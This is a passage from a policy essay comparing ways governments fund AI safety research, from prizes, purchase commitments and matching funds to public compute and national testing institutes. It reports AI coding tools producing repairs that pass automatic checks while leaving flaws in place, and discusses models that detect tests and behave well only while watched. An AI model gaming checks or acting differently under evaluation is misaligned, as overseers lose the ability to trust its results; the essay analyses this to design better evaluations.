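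Myers's $4 million estimate for steering research is probably too high for AI safety. Mathematicians and economists don't need new laboratories, and the Alignment Project attracted hundreds of applicants with grants that averaged about £450,000. These applicants presumably found it easiest to move, and some may have mostly redescribed their existing work. The finding that effects fade after four to five years is more worrying for a fund with short grants and no second round planned. Funding students before they specialise would avoid much of the switching cost, if there is time to train them.

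The Air Force result is the hardest to apply. It supports stating a broad problem and letting researchers choose the approach, which the Alignment Project largely did. However, the Air Force's open competitions succeeded partly because firms could pursue government and private customers at once, while a safety funder is looking for work without private customers.

A government could test all this directly. UK AISI could follow the 41 shortlisted projects it did not fund and compare the best of them with the weakest projects it funded. A sample this small could reveal only a very large effect, since even 153,076 NIH grants left a wide margin of error. Several countries could pool their results, or choose by lottery among applications that reviewers consider equally good. Howell notes that officials are usually reluctant to run experiments. A lottery among such applications would do little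 harm, because reviewers can't reliably tell them apart.

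## Prizes, purchase commitments and matching funds

Instead of grants, a government can use prizes or purchase commitments, which pay only for success, or matching funds, which add to what private funders give. Officials then don't have to guess which team will succeed. But prizes and purchase commitments work only if someone can state the target in advance, competitors can afford to fail, and a judge can tell whether a solution works.

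### A prize for repairing software

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. DARPA (2024) planned to award $29.5 million in total. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, and the top three won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

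The organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs. Most were new variations on old flaws, so the AI models could not have memorised the repairs. The seven systems then ran for about 143 hours while their makers looked on. Together they found 54 of the flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and repaired 25%. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, whereas *SoK*, an analysis of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports 25.

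The teams carried only part of the risk of failure, because each finalist received $85,000 worth of cloud computing and AI companies donated the use of their models. A breakdown could still hurt a team's result, and the systems that came second and third both stopped working partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at a university on the winning team, concluded that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have placed in the top three. The contest therefore rewarded dependable engineering at least as much as new ideas.

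Verifying the repairs was the hardest part. Software can check that a repaired program still runs, passes its usual tests and no longer crashes on the inputs that exposed the flaw. A repair can pass all these checks and still be wrong, so the organisers also examined the repairs by hand after the contest, as *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated repair, explains.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often AI repairs to software pass automatic checks but are wrong. They gave 63 software flaws to two ready-made AI programs, both using a model from early 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code produced repairs that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers found no correct repair for 20 of those. The other program's repairs passed the checks for 57 flaws, and 26 of those failed human review. To fix an endless loop, for example, the AI often capped the number of repetitions and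 left the cause in place. A prize of $10,000 for each flaw whose repair passed the automatic checks would have paid out $530,000 for Claude Code's repairs, including $200,000 for faulty ones. The two AI programs cost about $340 to run, while the human review took two person-weeks.

The scoring formula also matters. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, one competitor reported that a simulated entry that did nothing would have come third, according to *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019). The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge adjusted their rules during the competition. The semifinal accepted repairs only for flaws that a team had found itself, which hurt teams that were better at repairing flaws than finding them. The organisers dropped this rule for the final, which followed three unscored practice rounds. An organiser who announces a single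 contest with fixed rules cannot correct such mistakes.

To accept their prizes, teams had to publish their systems for anyone to use. But the systems run on large cloud clusters, which the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software often can't afford. DARPA and a partner agency added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that got the technology into real use.

### A promise to buy vaccines

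A prize usually pays for a solution, while a purchase commitment also pays for making and delivering it. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that then killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who had all helped to design the scheme, reviewed its results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

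The funders set the target, a vaccine that worked against the strains common in poor countries. Manufacturers paid for their own research and factories, and would have received nothing from the fund if their vaccines had failed its technical standards. A successful company agreed to charge at most $3.50 a dose for ten years and received a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to the supply it promised. Poor countries needed about 200 million doses a year, so a company that committed to 30 million a year could claim 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

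If the fund had paid a bonus on every dose without tying it to promised supply, a company without competitors could have built a small factory and still collected all the money, only more slowly.

By 2020 three vaccines existed, and more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The commitment's contribution is much less clear, because suitable vaccines were already in late-stage trials in 2007. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a valid comparison. The closest they found was the rotavirus vaccine, which poor countries introduced over a similar period without such a commitment. Pneumococcal vaccination in those countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccination did. If it had spread as slowly as rotavirus vaccination, 67 million fewer children would have received it. Two vaccines can spread at different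 speeds for many reasons, though, so this figure is at best suggestive.

The funders may also have paid too much. Both original manufacturers kept supplying the vaccine after the price fell to $2.90, which suggests at least one would have accepted less from the start. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) called for close scrutiny of the scheme because funders were already copying it for Covid-19 vaccines. Kremer and colleagues reply that more people die if the price is too low and companies refuse to take part. By one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk of refusal. That threshold varies widely with what else the money could have bought.

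Kremer and colleagues suspect that commitments to buy products still far from completion could do more good than commitments to buy nearly finished ones. They are harder to arrange, partly because a politician may have left office before the commitment produces results. Companies with nearly finished products also have the strongest reason to lobby, and they will press for a specification that fits what they already have. A government that promised to buy tools for monitoring AI systems should expect the same lobbying from companies that sell them.

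Specifying a product that nobody has made yet is also difficult. The vaccine scheme guarded against buying something useless by requiring the countries that received the doses to pay a small part of the price, about 20 cents. If they didn't want the vaccine, the fund paid nothing. A commitment for AI safety could similarly require developers to pay part of the cost of each tool. But developers might refuse a useful tool if it mainly protected outsiders.

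### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to get Covid-19 vaccines quickly. It combined purchase commitments with direct funding, and its purchase orders came to $29.2 billion, according to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*.

The companies chose how much risk to carry. The programme's chief recalled in a report by WGCU (2021) that Pfizer wanted no money in advance, only an assured market if its vaccine worked. The government promised it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, or $19.50 each. Moderna took $955 million in support before its vaccine was proven. The government also paid for large-scale production of some vaccines during their trials. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* calls this spending "at-risk" because the doses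 might have been useless.

The government spread this risk by backing vaccines that worked in different ways. By the end of January 2021, five of its six main candidates had reached final-stage trials and regulators had authorised two, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. These results don't show how much the purchase promises contributed. Demand for a Covid-19 vaccine was never in doubt, and Pfizer might well have developed one without the American order, which may mainly have secured early access for Americans.

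Pfizer's contract also left out the intellectual property rights that the government usually obtains, NPR's *Pfizer's Coronavirus Vaccine Supply Contract Excludes Many Taxpayer Protections* reported, so the company kept the knowledge behind the doses it sold. A commitment to buy AI safety methods on such terms would lose much of its value, because other developers need the knowledge behind those methods.

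When Operation Warp Speed ordered vaccines, clinical trials and a drug regulator had long been in place to verify success. No agency has an equally trusted way to establish that an AI system's aims are safe.

### Why alignment is harder to reward

Unlike a vaccine, an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. Suppose a government offers $50 million for a model that never deceives its testers in 10,000 trial conversations. An honest model would win. A model trained on very similar conversations would get the same score, even if it deceived people elsewhere, and so would a model that could recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

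The midtraining experiment that the Alignment Project helped fund produced a mild version of this problem. Either version of the model could have won a prize for the best answers in conversation, but only one usually followed its rules.

Prize money makes the problem worse because it gives competitors a reason to train for the test. Keeping the test questions secret stops people from training on them, but doesn't stop a model from detecting that it is being tested. The organiser of an alignment prize also can't always know the right answer. DARPA knew where the planted flaws were, but nobody has a list of the unwanted aims a new model has picked up in training.

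Prizes suit some research goals but not others, as a bill in the US Congress illustrates. The U.S. Senate's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025) would authorise $10 million through 2030 for prizes in two fields, resistance to attacks and interpretability. Entrants in the first field could submit models for experts to attack, which would test resistance directly. For interpretability, officials would consider criteria such as how far an entry advances "broadly applicable principles" and how likely it is to create standards. These criteria are sensible, but applying them takes the same kind of judgement as reviewing a grant. The main difference from a grant is that the researchers have already done the work at their own expense.

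Some safety goals do allow a fairly strict test:

| Goal | Possible test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Find and repair planted flaws, with human review of the repairs | Flaws unlike the planted ones |
| Resistance to a defined attack | Independent experts get 1,000 hours to extract forbidden instructions from a model | Methods of attack that nobody has thought of |
| Software that meets a specification | A computer checks a mathematical proof | Whether the specification covers everything that matters |
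| Cheaper safety filters | Block the same share of dangerous requests with half the computing power | Requests unlike those in the test |
| Detecting hidden aims | Organisers secretly train some models to pursue an odd aim, and entrants must identify the models and the aims | Whether aims that arise by accident look similar |

The last goal comes closest to alignment and copies DARPA's practice of planting the answer. It would reward methods of inspecting models rather than models that behave well, so a competitor could not win by training a model to please the judges. But a method that is good at finding planted aims might be poor at finding others. For cheaper filters, a purchase commitment would work better than a prize, because government departments use AI themselves and could promise to buy the first filter that met the standard.

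### The AI Grand Challenges Act

A more ambitious bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), would have the National Science Foundation run a programme of AI prizes. Each winner would receive at least $1 million, and the foundation could award prizes of more than $50 million. For every contest, it would have to publish a precise problem, measures of success and a method for checking results.

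Safety research would be eligible for prizes but not guaranteed any. The bill lists 16 categories, from energy to agriculture, and the last covers general problems of AI such as robustness, interpretability, safety and privacy. The foundation would be required to hold only one contest, on cancer, with at least $10 million for each winner. Cancer is also an easier subject for a prize, because doctors can measure whether patients live longer.

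The bill provides no money. The foundation could accept contributions from other agencies, companies and charities, but could not consider them when choosing winners. The bill does not stop contributors from influencing the choice of problem, and that influence may matter more. For example, an AI company could offer to pay for a contest on making models follow instructions, a problem it already has strong reasons to solve.

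Congress has moved slowly on the bill. FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes for using AI* reports that an earlier version failed to advance in 2024. Members of both parties reintroduced it in both chambers on 9 February 2026. The House Science Committee took up several other AI bills in June but not this one. In September the House version was still in committee without a vote, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

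### Matching funds that reward agreement

The state has to choose the target of a prize, but it can let others choose what a matching fund supports. If the fund matched contributions dollar for dollar, however, a company could pay half the cost of research that only it would use and get public money for the rest.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed a formula that gives more public money to projects with many supporters. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl had published it in 2019 as a way of financing public goods. To find a project's total budget, the state takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots together and squares the sum:

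*total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²*

The state pays the difference between this total and what the contributors gave. If three developers give $4 million each, the square root of each contribution (in millions) is 2. The roots add up to 6, and 6 squared is 36, so the project receives $36 million, of which $12 million comes from the developers and $24 million from the state. If a single developer gives $12 million, squaring the root returns the same $12 million, and the state adds nothing.

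| Contributions | Private money | Project receives | State adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer gives $12 million | $12 million | $12 million | $0 |
| Three developers give $4 million each | $12 million | $36 million | $24 million |
| Six developers give $2 million each | $12 million | $72 million | $60 million |
| One developer gives $12 million under three names | $12 million | $36 million | $24 million |

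The formula offsets each developer's reason to hold back. When three developers give $4 million each, one more dollar from any of them raises the project's budget by about $3. A developer gains by giving that dollar if it expects at least 33 cents of benefit from each dollar of research. If all three keep giving until their benefit falls to that level, their combined benefit from the last dollar of research is $1, which meets Samuelson's rule for the right amount of a public good, counting only the benefits to these three developers.

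However, the formula does not count benefits to people who do not contribute. In the earlier example of a project to catch deceptive models, most of the benefit went to people outside the industry. Trout would therefore combine the match with a compulsory fee that developers of the largest models pay the government for each training run. The fee would rise with the risk of disaster, as estimated in a survey of experts. Research that made the public safer would then save developers money, giving them a reason to support it. Without such a fee, quadratic matching would steer public money towards whatever developers find useful.

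The formula is also easy to cheat. A developer that would receive no match for its $12 million could split the money equally between two subsidiaries and a friendly foundation, and draw $24 million from the state. With ten contributors instead of three, it would draw $108 million. There are few frontier developers, so officials could probably keep track of them, but the universities, charities and start-ups that depend on those developers would be harder to police.

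Collusion between real companies would be even harder to catch. Suppose three developers each propose a project in their own laboratory, and each gives $4 million to all three projects. Each developer pays $12 million and gets a project worth $36 million, and the state pays $72 million in total. No one has used a false name, and the companies can say they value each other's research. Trout mentions both kinds of cheating and calls for basic defences against them, but also wants projects to need only minimal vetting, which seems optimistic. A government could at least cap the match for each project and refuse to match money for work in a contributor's own laboratory, although both rules would weaken the incentive that makes the formula attractive.

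### Making insurers pay for research

In a later article, Trout argues that compulsory insurance could get developers to fund safety research together. An insurer saves money when research prevents accidents, and some insurers in other industries have paid for safety research. But if five insurers each covered one AI developer, each would gain only part of the benefit from a discovery that all developers could use. The insurers would underinvest for the same reason developers do.

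Trout's solution is a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, designed so that a single specialised insurer covers all the major developers. Ideally, this insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers. It would benefit whenever shared research prevented any of the developers from causing an insured accident, and the developers would pay for that research through their premiums. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer that it owned alone, because the risk would stay with the developer.

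The plan works only up to the limit of the insurance. Suppose the law requires $20 billion of cover and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. Preventing the disaster would save the insurer at most $20 billion, so the insurer would still spend too little on the worst risks. If AI killed everyone, the insurer would pay no claims. The fee in Trout's 2024 proposal avoids this problem because developers would pay it before any disaster, though the fee depends on experts' guesses about the risk.

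Insurance can also make customers less careful, since someone else pays for part of the harm. Insurers can respond by inspecting customers and charging risky ones more, but critics point to insurers that set prices too low to win business, or encouraged customers to adopt safety measures just for show. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but if it were a mutual, the companies it was supposed to discipline would own it, and they might prefer low premiums to strict inspections. The insurer would also have very few past catastrophes from which to learn what makes a developer dangerous.

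### Tax credits

A tax credit lets a company subtract part of its research spending from its tax bill. Trout's article cites proposals for tax incentives aimed at AI safety. With a tax credit, the government doesn't need reviewers, and the company can start work immediately. But the company chooses the projects and will tend to favor those that also help its products.

A developer can also relabel work it already does as safety research to claim a larger tax credit. With a 20% credit for safety research, a developer that spends $100 million on it saves $20 million in tax. If the developer also reclassifies $200 million of its existing work on human feedback, it saves another $40 million without doing anything new. Limiting the credit to increases in spending does not solve this, because relabelled spending looks like an increase. Tax inspectors would have to distinguish safety work from product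 work, which specialists already find difficult.

A tax credit for payments to outsiders, such as universities and independent testing firms, would be easier to check because an inspector could ask the recipient what it did for the money. It would also support people who have less reason to please the developer than its own staff do. But a developer that makes a loss owes little or no corporate income tax, so the credit would not influence its decisions unless the state paid the credit in cash or let the developer use it in later years.

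## Public computing power and government laboratories

Instead of supporting outside research through grants, prizes and tax credits, a government can buy the computers and employ the researchers itself. It then decides who may use the computers for large experiments, and when a project ends it can move the people and machines to another problem without a new call for proposals. It also gains staff who can judge whether a company's claims about its model are true. However, it has to run a laboratory and keep replacing chips that age quickly.

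### The rule that decides who gets the time

Governments usually announce how many chips they are buying. What research the chips support depends more on who may use them.

Imagine a public computer with 5,000 chips running all year, which makes about 44 million chip-hours. Safety researchers submit 3% of the requests for time and are as likely to succeed as anyone else. The same machine then does very different amounts of safety research under different rules:

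| Allocation rule | Chip-hours for safety research |
|---|---|
| Open competition on scientific merit | 1.3 million |
| 60% reserved for start-ups, open competition for the rest | 0.5 million |
| 10% reserved for safety research | 4.4 million |

A reserve can also waste computing time. If good safety teams need only 2 million hours, the rest will go unused or be given to projects that are safety research in name only. The operator could avoid this by releasing unclaimed hours to everyone else after a few weeks.

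The choice of chips also affects which research a public supercomputer can support. Britain is spending £400 million on next-generation chips for its AI supercomputer, including £150 million for chips that specialise in running finished models, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The spending is partly meant to give British chip companies an early customer. The specialised chips suit researchers who test existing models, but are less useful for training new ones.

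### The American and British programmes

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and students access to computing power, data and software. It began as a pilot in 2024 and mostly distributes time on existing public supercomputers and credits donated by companies. Its first call for proposals prioritized safe, secure and trustworthy AI, alongside health and the environment.

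NAIRR has little money. In 2023, a federal task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years, or more than $400 million a year. The spending bill that the House of Representatives passed for 2026 provided $30 million, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*. If renting an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, costs $2 an hour, $30 million would rent about 1,700 of them for a year.

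In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to make NAIRR permanent. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, feared that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This is a good argument for public compute, but public compute supports safety research only to the extent that academics choose to use it for that.

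Britain has spent more for its size. Its AI Research Resource offers free computing time to researchers and young companies. The largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips and cost about £225 million. The government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and planned a sixfold expansion at Cambridge by spring 2026, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). It also set aside up to £250 million for cloud computing. In 2023 the government founded what is now the AI Security Institute and promised it priority access to the national machines, while safety researchers elsewhere have to compete with biologists and start-ups.

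### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

The European Union buys supercomputers jointly with participating countries through a body called EuroHPC. It has deployed 12 of them and oversees 19 "AI factories", which give small companies free help and computing time, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The most powerful supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has the capacity of about 24,000 H100 chips.

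Researchers can apply for time on the supercomputers, but the wait can be long. IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* lists two deadlines that year for the largest allocations, 4 May and 19 October, with decisions up to six months later. A team that missed the May deadline might have to wait until April 2027 for an answer, and several new generations of models could appear in that time.

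The planned gigafactories are much larger. EuroHPC wants four medium-sized sites and three large ones, and the *CfT AIGF Tender Specifications V1* (2026) set these minimum terms:

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at first (in H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money at first | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money, at most | €400 million | €800 million |
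| Number planned | 4 | 3 |

National governments must at least match the EU's contribution, which brings the planned public total to about €10 billion. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) puts the expected private investment at another €20 billion. Only about €1 billion of the EU's share is firm, and the rest depends on its next long-term budget, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Eighteen governments have pledged about €3 billion, while the Dutch government said it had no room in its budget (Antena 3, *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*).

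Private consortia will build and run these sites, which the public will not own. Governments will buy computing time in advance, much as donors promised to buy vaccines. If the first €2 billion of EU and national money is spread over five years and an H100-hour costs €2, governments would get the equivalent of about 23,000 chips running constantly, roughly a tenth of the initial minimum capacity. They would get less if the price included a lot of technical support.

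A tenth of a gigafactory is far less useful than a whole one for training a large model. At typical efficiency, the first 25,000 chips at a medium site could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about four months. The public's share of that site would take about three and a half years. Governments can ask for a single large block of time for such a job, but the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide it.

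EuroHPC divides the public's time by type of service. At medium sites, half initially goes to platforms where scientists and developers build models, and half to ready-made AI services for public administrations and small companies. At large sites the split is 60 to 40. The ready-made services include filters and auditing tools that help users follow the EU's AI Act, but these apply existing safety methods rather than develop new ones. The split reserves no time for safety research. If governments reserved even 5% of their time for it, safety researchers would get about €20 million of computing a year under the same assumptions, several times the total cloud credits the Alignment Project offered.

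None of the American, British or European programmes appears to guarantee outside safety researchers a fixed share of computing time. Reserving time for them would be one of the cheapest ways for a government to support them, because it has already decided to pay for the machines. The main drawback is that other research would lose that time.

### A government laboratory that tests models

Computing time alone does not give researchers access to the most capable models. A government laboratory can negotiate that access, and companies may trust it with information they would not give to a rival or a university.

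The UK AI Security Institute, part of a government department, is the leading example. By January 2026 it had over 100 technical staff, some of them formerly at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The government created a special recruitment team to find them. The institute received £240 million in the 2025 spending review, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

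By January the AI Security Institute had tested 30 frontier models. It relies on cooperation from their developers, and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. It can compare rival companies' models on the same tests, which no developer is well placed to do. For example, it found that two leading Chinese models with downloadable weights were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government could use this result to estimate how long it has to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model.

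The institute also publishes research, including ten papers at a major machine-learning conference in 2025 and a study in *Science* of how AI persuades people. Its staff help run the grants for outside researchers, which would be hard to do well without technical knowledge.

It is harder to judge how much government laboratories add to safety research, because a safety researcher who leaves Anthropic for one can no longer change Anthropic's models directly. The move is more clearly worthwhile if the researcher will mainly check companies' claims, since people have good reason to doubt a company's checks of its own claims.

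The institute's weakness is that it depends on the companies it examines. A developer that disliked its findings could delay access to the next model, or show it the finished product but not the training. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab may face a similar problem. The government is putting £100 million into the lab, while OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models in the wider biosecurity programme, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The lab might find it awkward to report that one of those models helps people make biological weapons.

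### The American centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026, has a similar task but gets only $10 million a year. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, yet the center's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

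The centre also shows how politics can disrupt a public laboratory. Its director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. In October the government planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

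Some observers think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Others fear that officials will soften its findings to please the technology industry. Either way, the end of publication is a loss because outside researchers can't check the results and other developers can't learn from them, though officials may still use them.

| | UK institute | US centre |
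|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About £66 million, with another £120 million promised | $10 million |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Parent agency limited to 15 special expert hires |
| Access to models | Voluntary cooperation; 30 models tested by January 2026 | Voluntary cooperation; takes part in federal testing before release |
| Publication | Regular papers and reports | Stopped by August 2026 |

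Members of Congress from both parties want to give the centre more money but have not agreed on how much. The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, called that too little and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He withdrew another amendment that would have removed the limit on expert hires. Roll Call reports that the committee's chairman supported a higher budget but did not want to endanger the bill.

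The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, includes the $100 million a year, but only for 2027 to 2029. The centre could also charge large frontier developers fees to cover its costs, so it would not depend entirely on Congress. The draft removes the limit of 15 expert hires and allows salaries up to the vice-president's, a little under $300,000. That would help with hiring, though the best-paid researchers at AI companies earn far more.

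Two other parts of the draft would limit what the public gets for its money. The centre would need a company's consent to publish information the company gave it for this work, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. Companies would probably share more on these terms, but if the centre learned from a developer's confidential records that a model was dangerous, it might be unable to warn the public. The section that creates the centre would also expire after three years, which would make it harder to recruit people with secure jobs.

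An authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money, so the centre would need a separate appropriation even if either bill passed. Like the AI Grand Challenges Act, both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless they pass first.

### The Genesis Mission

The US government is spending much more on AI for science. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, aims to speed up research by connecting scientists with data, computing power and AI tools. In July 2026 the government announced more than $5 billion for the mission and selected 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, according to *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026).

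Reports differ on how much of the $5 billion those projects will get. Skinner (2026) describes the 278 awards as sharing up to $5 billion, an average of up to $18 million each. But Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026) puts the competition's total at $293 million, or about $1 million each. The smaller figure seems more plausible because the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes contributions from over 15 agencies that also include datasets, research facilities and other funding opportunities.

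Much of the money comes from the existing budgets of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal spending on science is set to fall in 2027, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. Some of the research this money supports will therefore replace other public research, possibly including work on AI safety.

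In October, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. Credits cost a company less than their face value if it has spare capacity, and they can turn scientists into future customers. The credits let scientists run experiments they could not otherwise afford, but scientists can spend them only on what the donor sells, which seldom includes access to the internals of a closed model.

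The announcements list no money for making AI itself safe. The closest work is in biosecurity. The National Institutes of Health added a challenge on detecting biological threats and tracing their source, and the Defense Department is spending $30 million in 2026 on a computing project for biosecurity and expects that to grow to $150 million in 2027. Such work could limit the damage if someone used AI to make a weapon, but it does not make the AI less likely to help make one. The 12 larger projects that received $159 million in October include work on fusion, quantum computing, chip design and scientific software.

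Some of the 278 projects may include research on reliability or security that the summaries don't mention. If even 1% of the $5 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $50 million, more than the Alignment Project's total funding.

The Genesis Mission shows that a government can move quickly when its leaders care about a subject. It went from an executive order to 278 awards in eight months, about as long as the much smaller Alignment Project took to choose 60.

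### Models built with public money

A state can also pay to build its own model. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model they had trained on a public supercomputer. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and covers more than 1,000 languages. Anyone can download it, along with the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data.

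This openness is the best reason for a safety researcher to want such a model. If Apertus lied to its users in some situations, a researcher could look for the training examples that encouraged the lies by searching the data, comparing versions saved at different points in training, and retraining a small version without the suspicious examples. Outsiders can observe a commercial model's lies but can't trace them to training examples, and the same is true of a model anyone can download if the company releases only the finished version.

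Apertus is far from the frontier, however. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. The larger version learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which gives:

*6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations*

That is about a sixteenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Isambard-AI could do the same computing in roughly five weeks, so other governments could train similar models. But behaviour such as noticing a test and acting differently during it may appear mainly in more capable systems, and researchers can't study it in a model too weak to show it.

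Anyone who downloads an open public model can remove its safeguards, and its makers can't take the model back. This matters little if the model is weaker than others already available for download, but it would matter much more if a government tried to match the most capable models and still released everything.

### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

CERN is the laboratory near Geneva where European countries pool their money to study particle physics. People have used "CERN for AI" to describe very different plans, and objections to one often don't apply to another.

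A gigafactory sells computing time to customers who decide what to do with it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared the gigafactories to a CERN for AI when she announced them in 2025, but they only slightly resemble CERN, which runs experiments that scientists have chosen together.

In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European-led laboratory that would employ its own researchers and develop advanced, trustworthy AI. It would cost about €30–35 billion over the first three years. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, considered a narrower project in which countries would jointly fund only safety research and give it large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made the most radical proposal,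 a single multinational laboratory called MAGIC that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

The strongest argument for these plans is that a public laboratory could do large experiments that no company has a reason to pay for. For example, it could train the same model in ten different ways to find out which method makes the model least likely to deceive people, and publish all the results. A university can't afford this at the scale of a frontier model, and a company that could afford it would be paying for nine models it doesn't intend to sell and for findings its rivals could use. Several countries could share the cost, which would also reduce each one's temptation to wait for the others to fund the work.

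The usual objection to a government laboratory is its cost. The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would spend around €11 billion a year, about 3% of what large American technology companies spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. It wouldn't need to match their combined spending, because it wouldn't have to serve hundreds of millions of customers. The UK AI Security Institute is a more telling comparison, since it tests frontier models for less than a hundredth of the laboratory's budget. To justify the extra spending, the laboratory has to offer something that testing can't, such as control over the training.

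The laboratory could afford to pay 500 researchers $1 million each, which would take up about 4% of its budget. Public-sector pay rules and the small number of suitable people would be bigger obstacles. Ho and colleagues warned that a safety laboratory could draw researchers away from frontier developers, where they may have more influence on the systems people use.

International projects also tend to be slow. CERN's member states approved its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994, and it started up in 2008. A data centre is much easier to build, but the gigafactories are already behind schedule. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could complete their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).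 It moved the deadline for large sites to 3 December and later to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The first sites are unlikely to open before 2028, three years after the announcement. A laboratory could start sooner by renting computing power.

Security is a more serious difficulty for a laboratory that trains frontier models. A thief who copied the parameters would have the model, and a project with staff from twenty countries gives foreign intelligence services many ways to gain access. CERN has less to hide because it publishes its physics. A frontier laboratory would have to keep its models secret while publishing what it learned about safety, and people would sometimes disagree about which results were safe to release. The gigafactories would not necessarily be suitable for such work, since EuroHPC does not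 require them to be able to handle classified information.

The public laboratory could also become another competitor in the race to build more powerful AI. If it came close to the frontier, companies might cut their testing to stay ahead, and governments that had spent billions on it would want products and prestige. This objection is strongest against the European-led plan, whose supporters want Europe to catch up. MAGIC avoids the problem by banning everyone else from the frontier, but it then depends mostly on the ban, which the United States and China would both have to accept.

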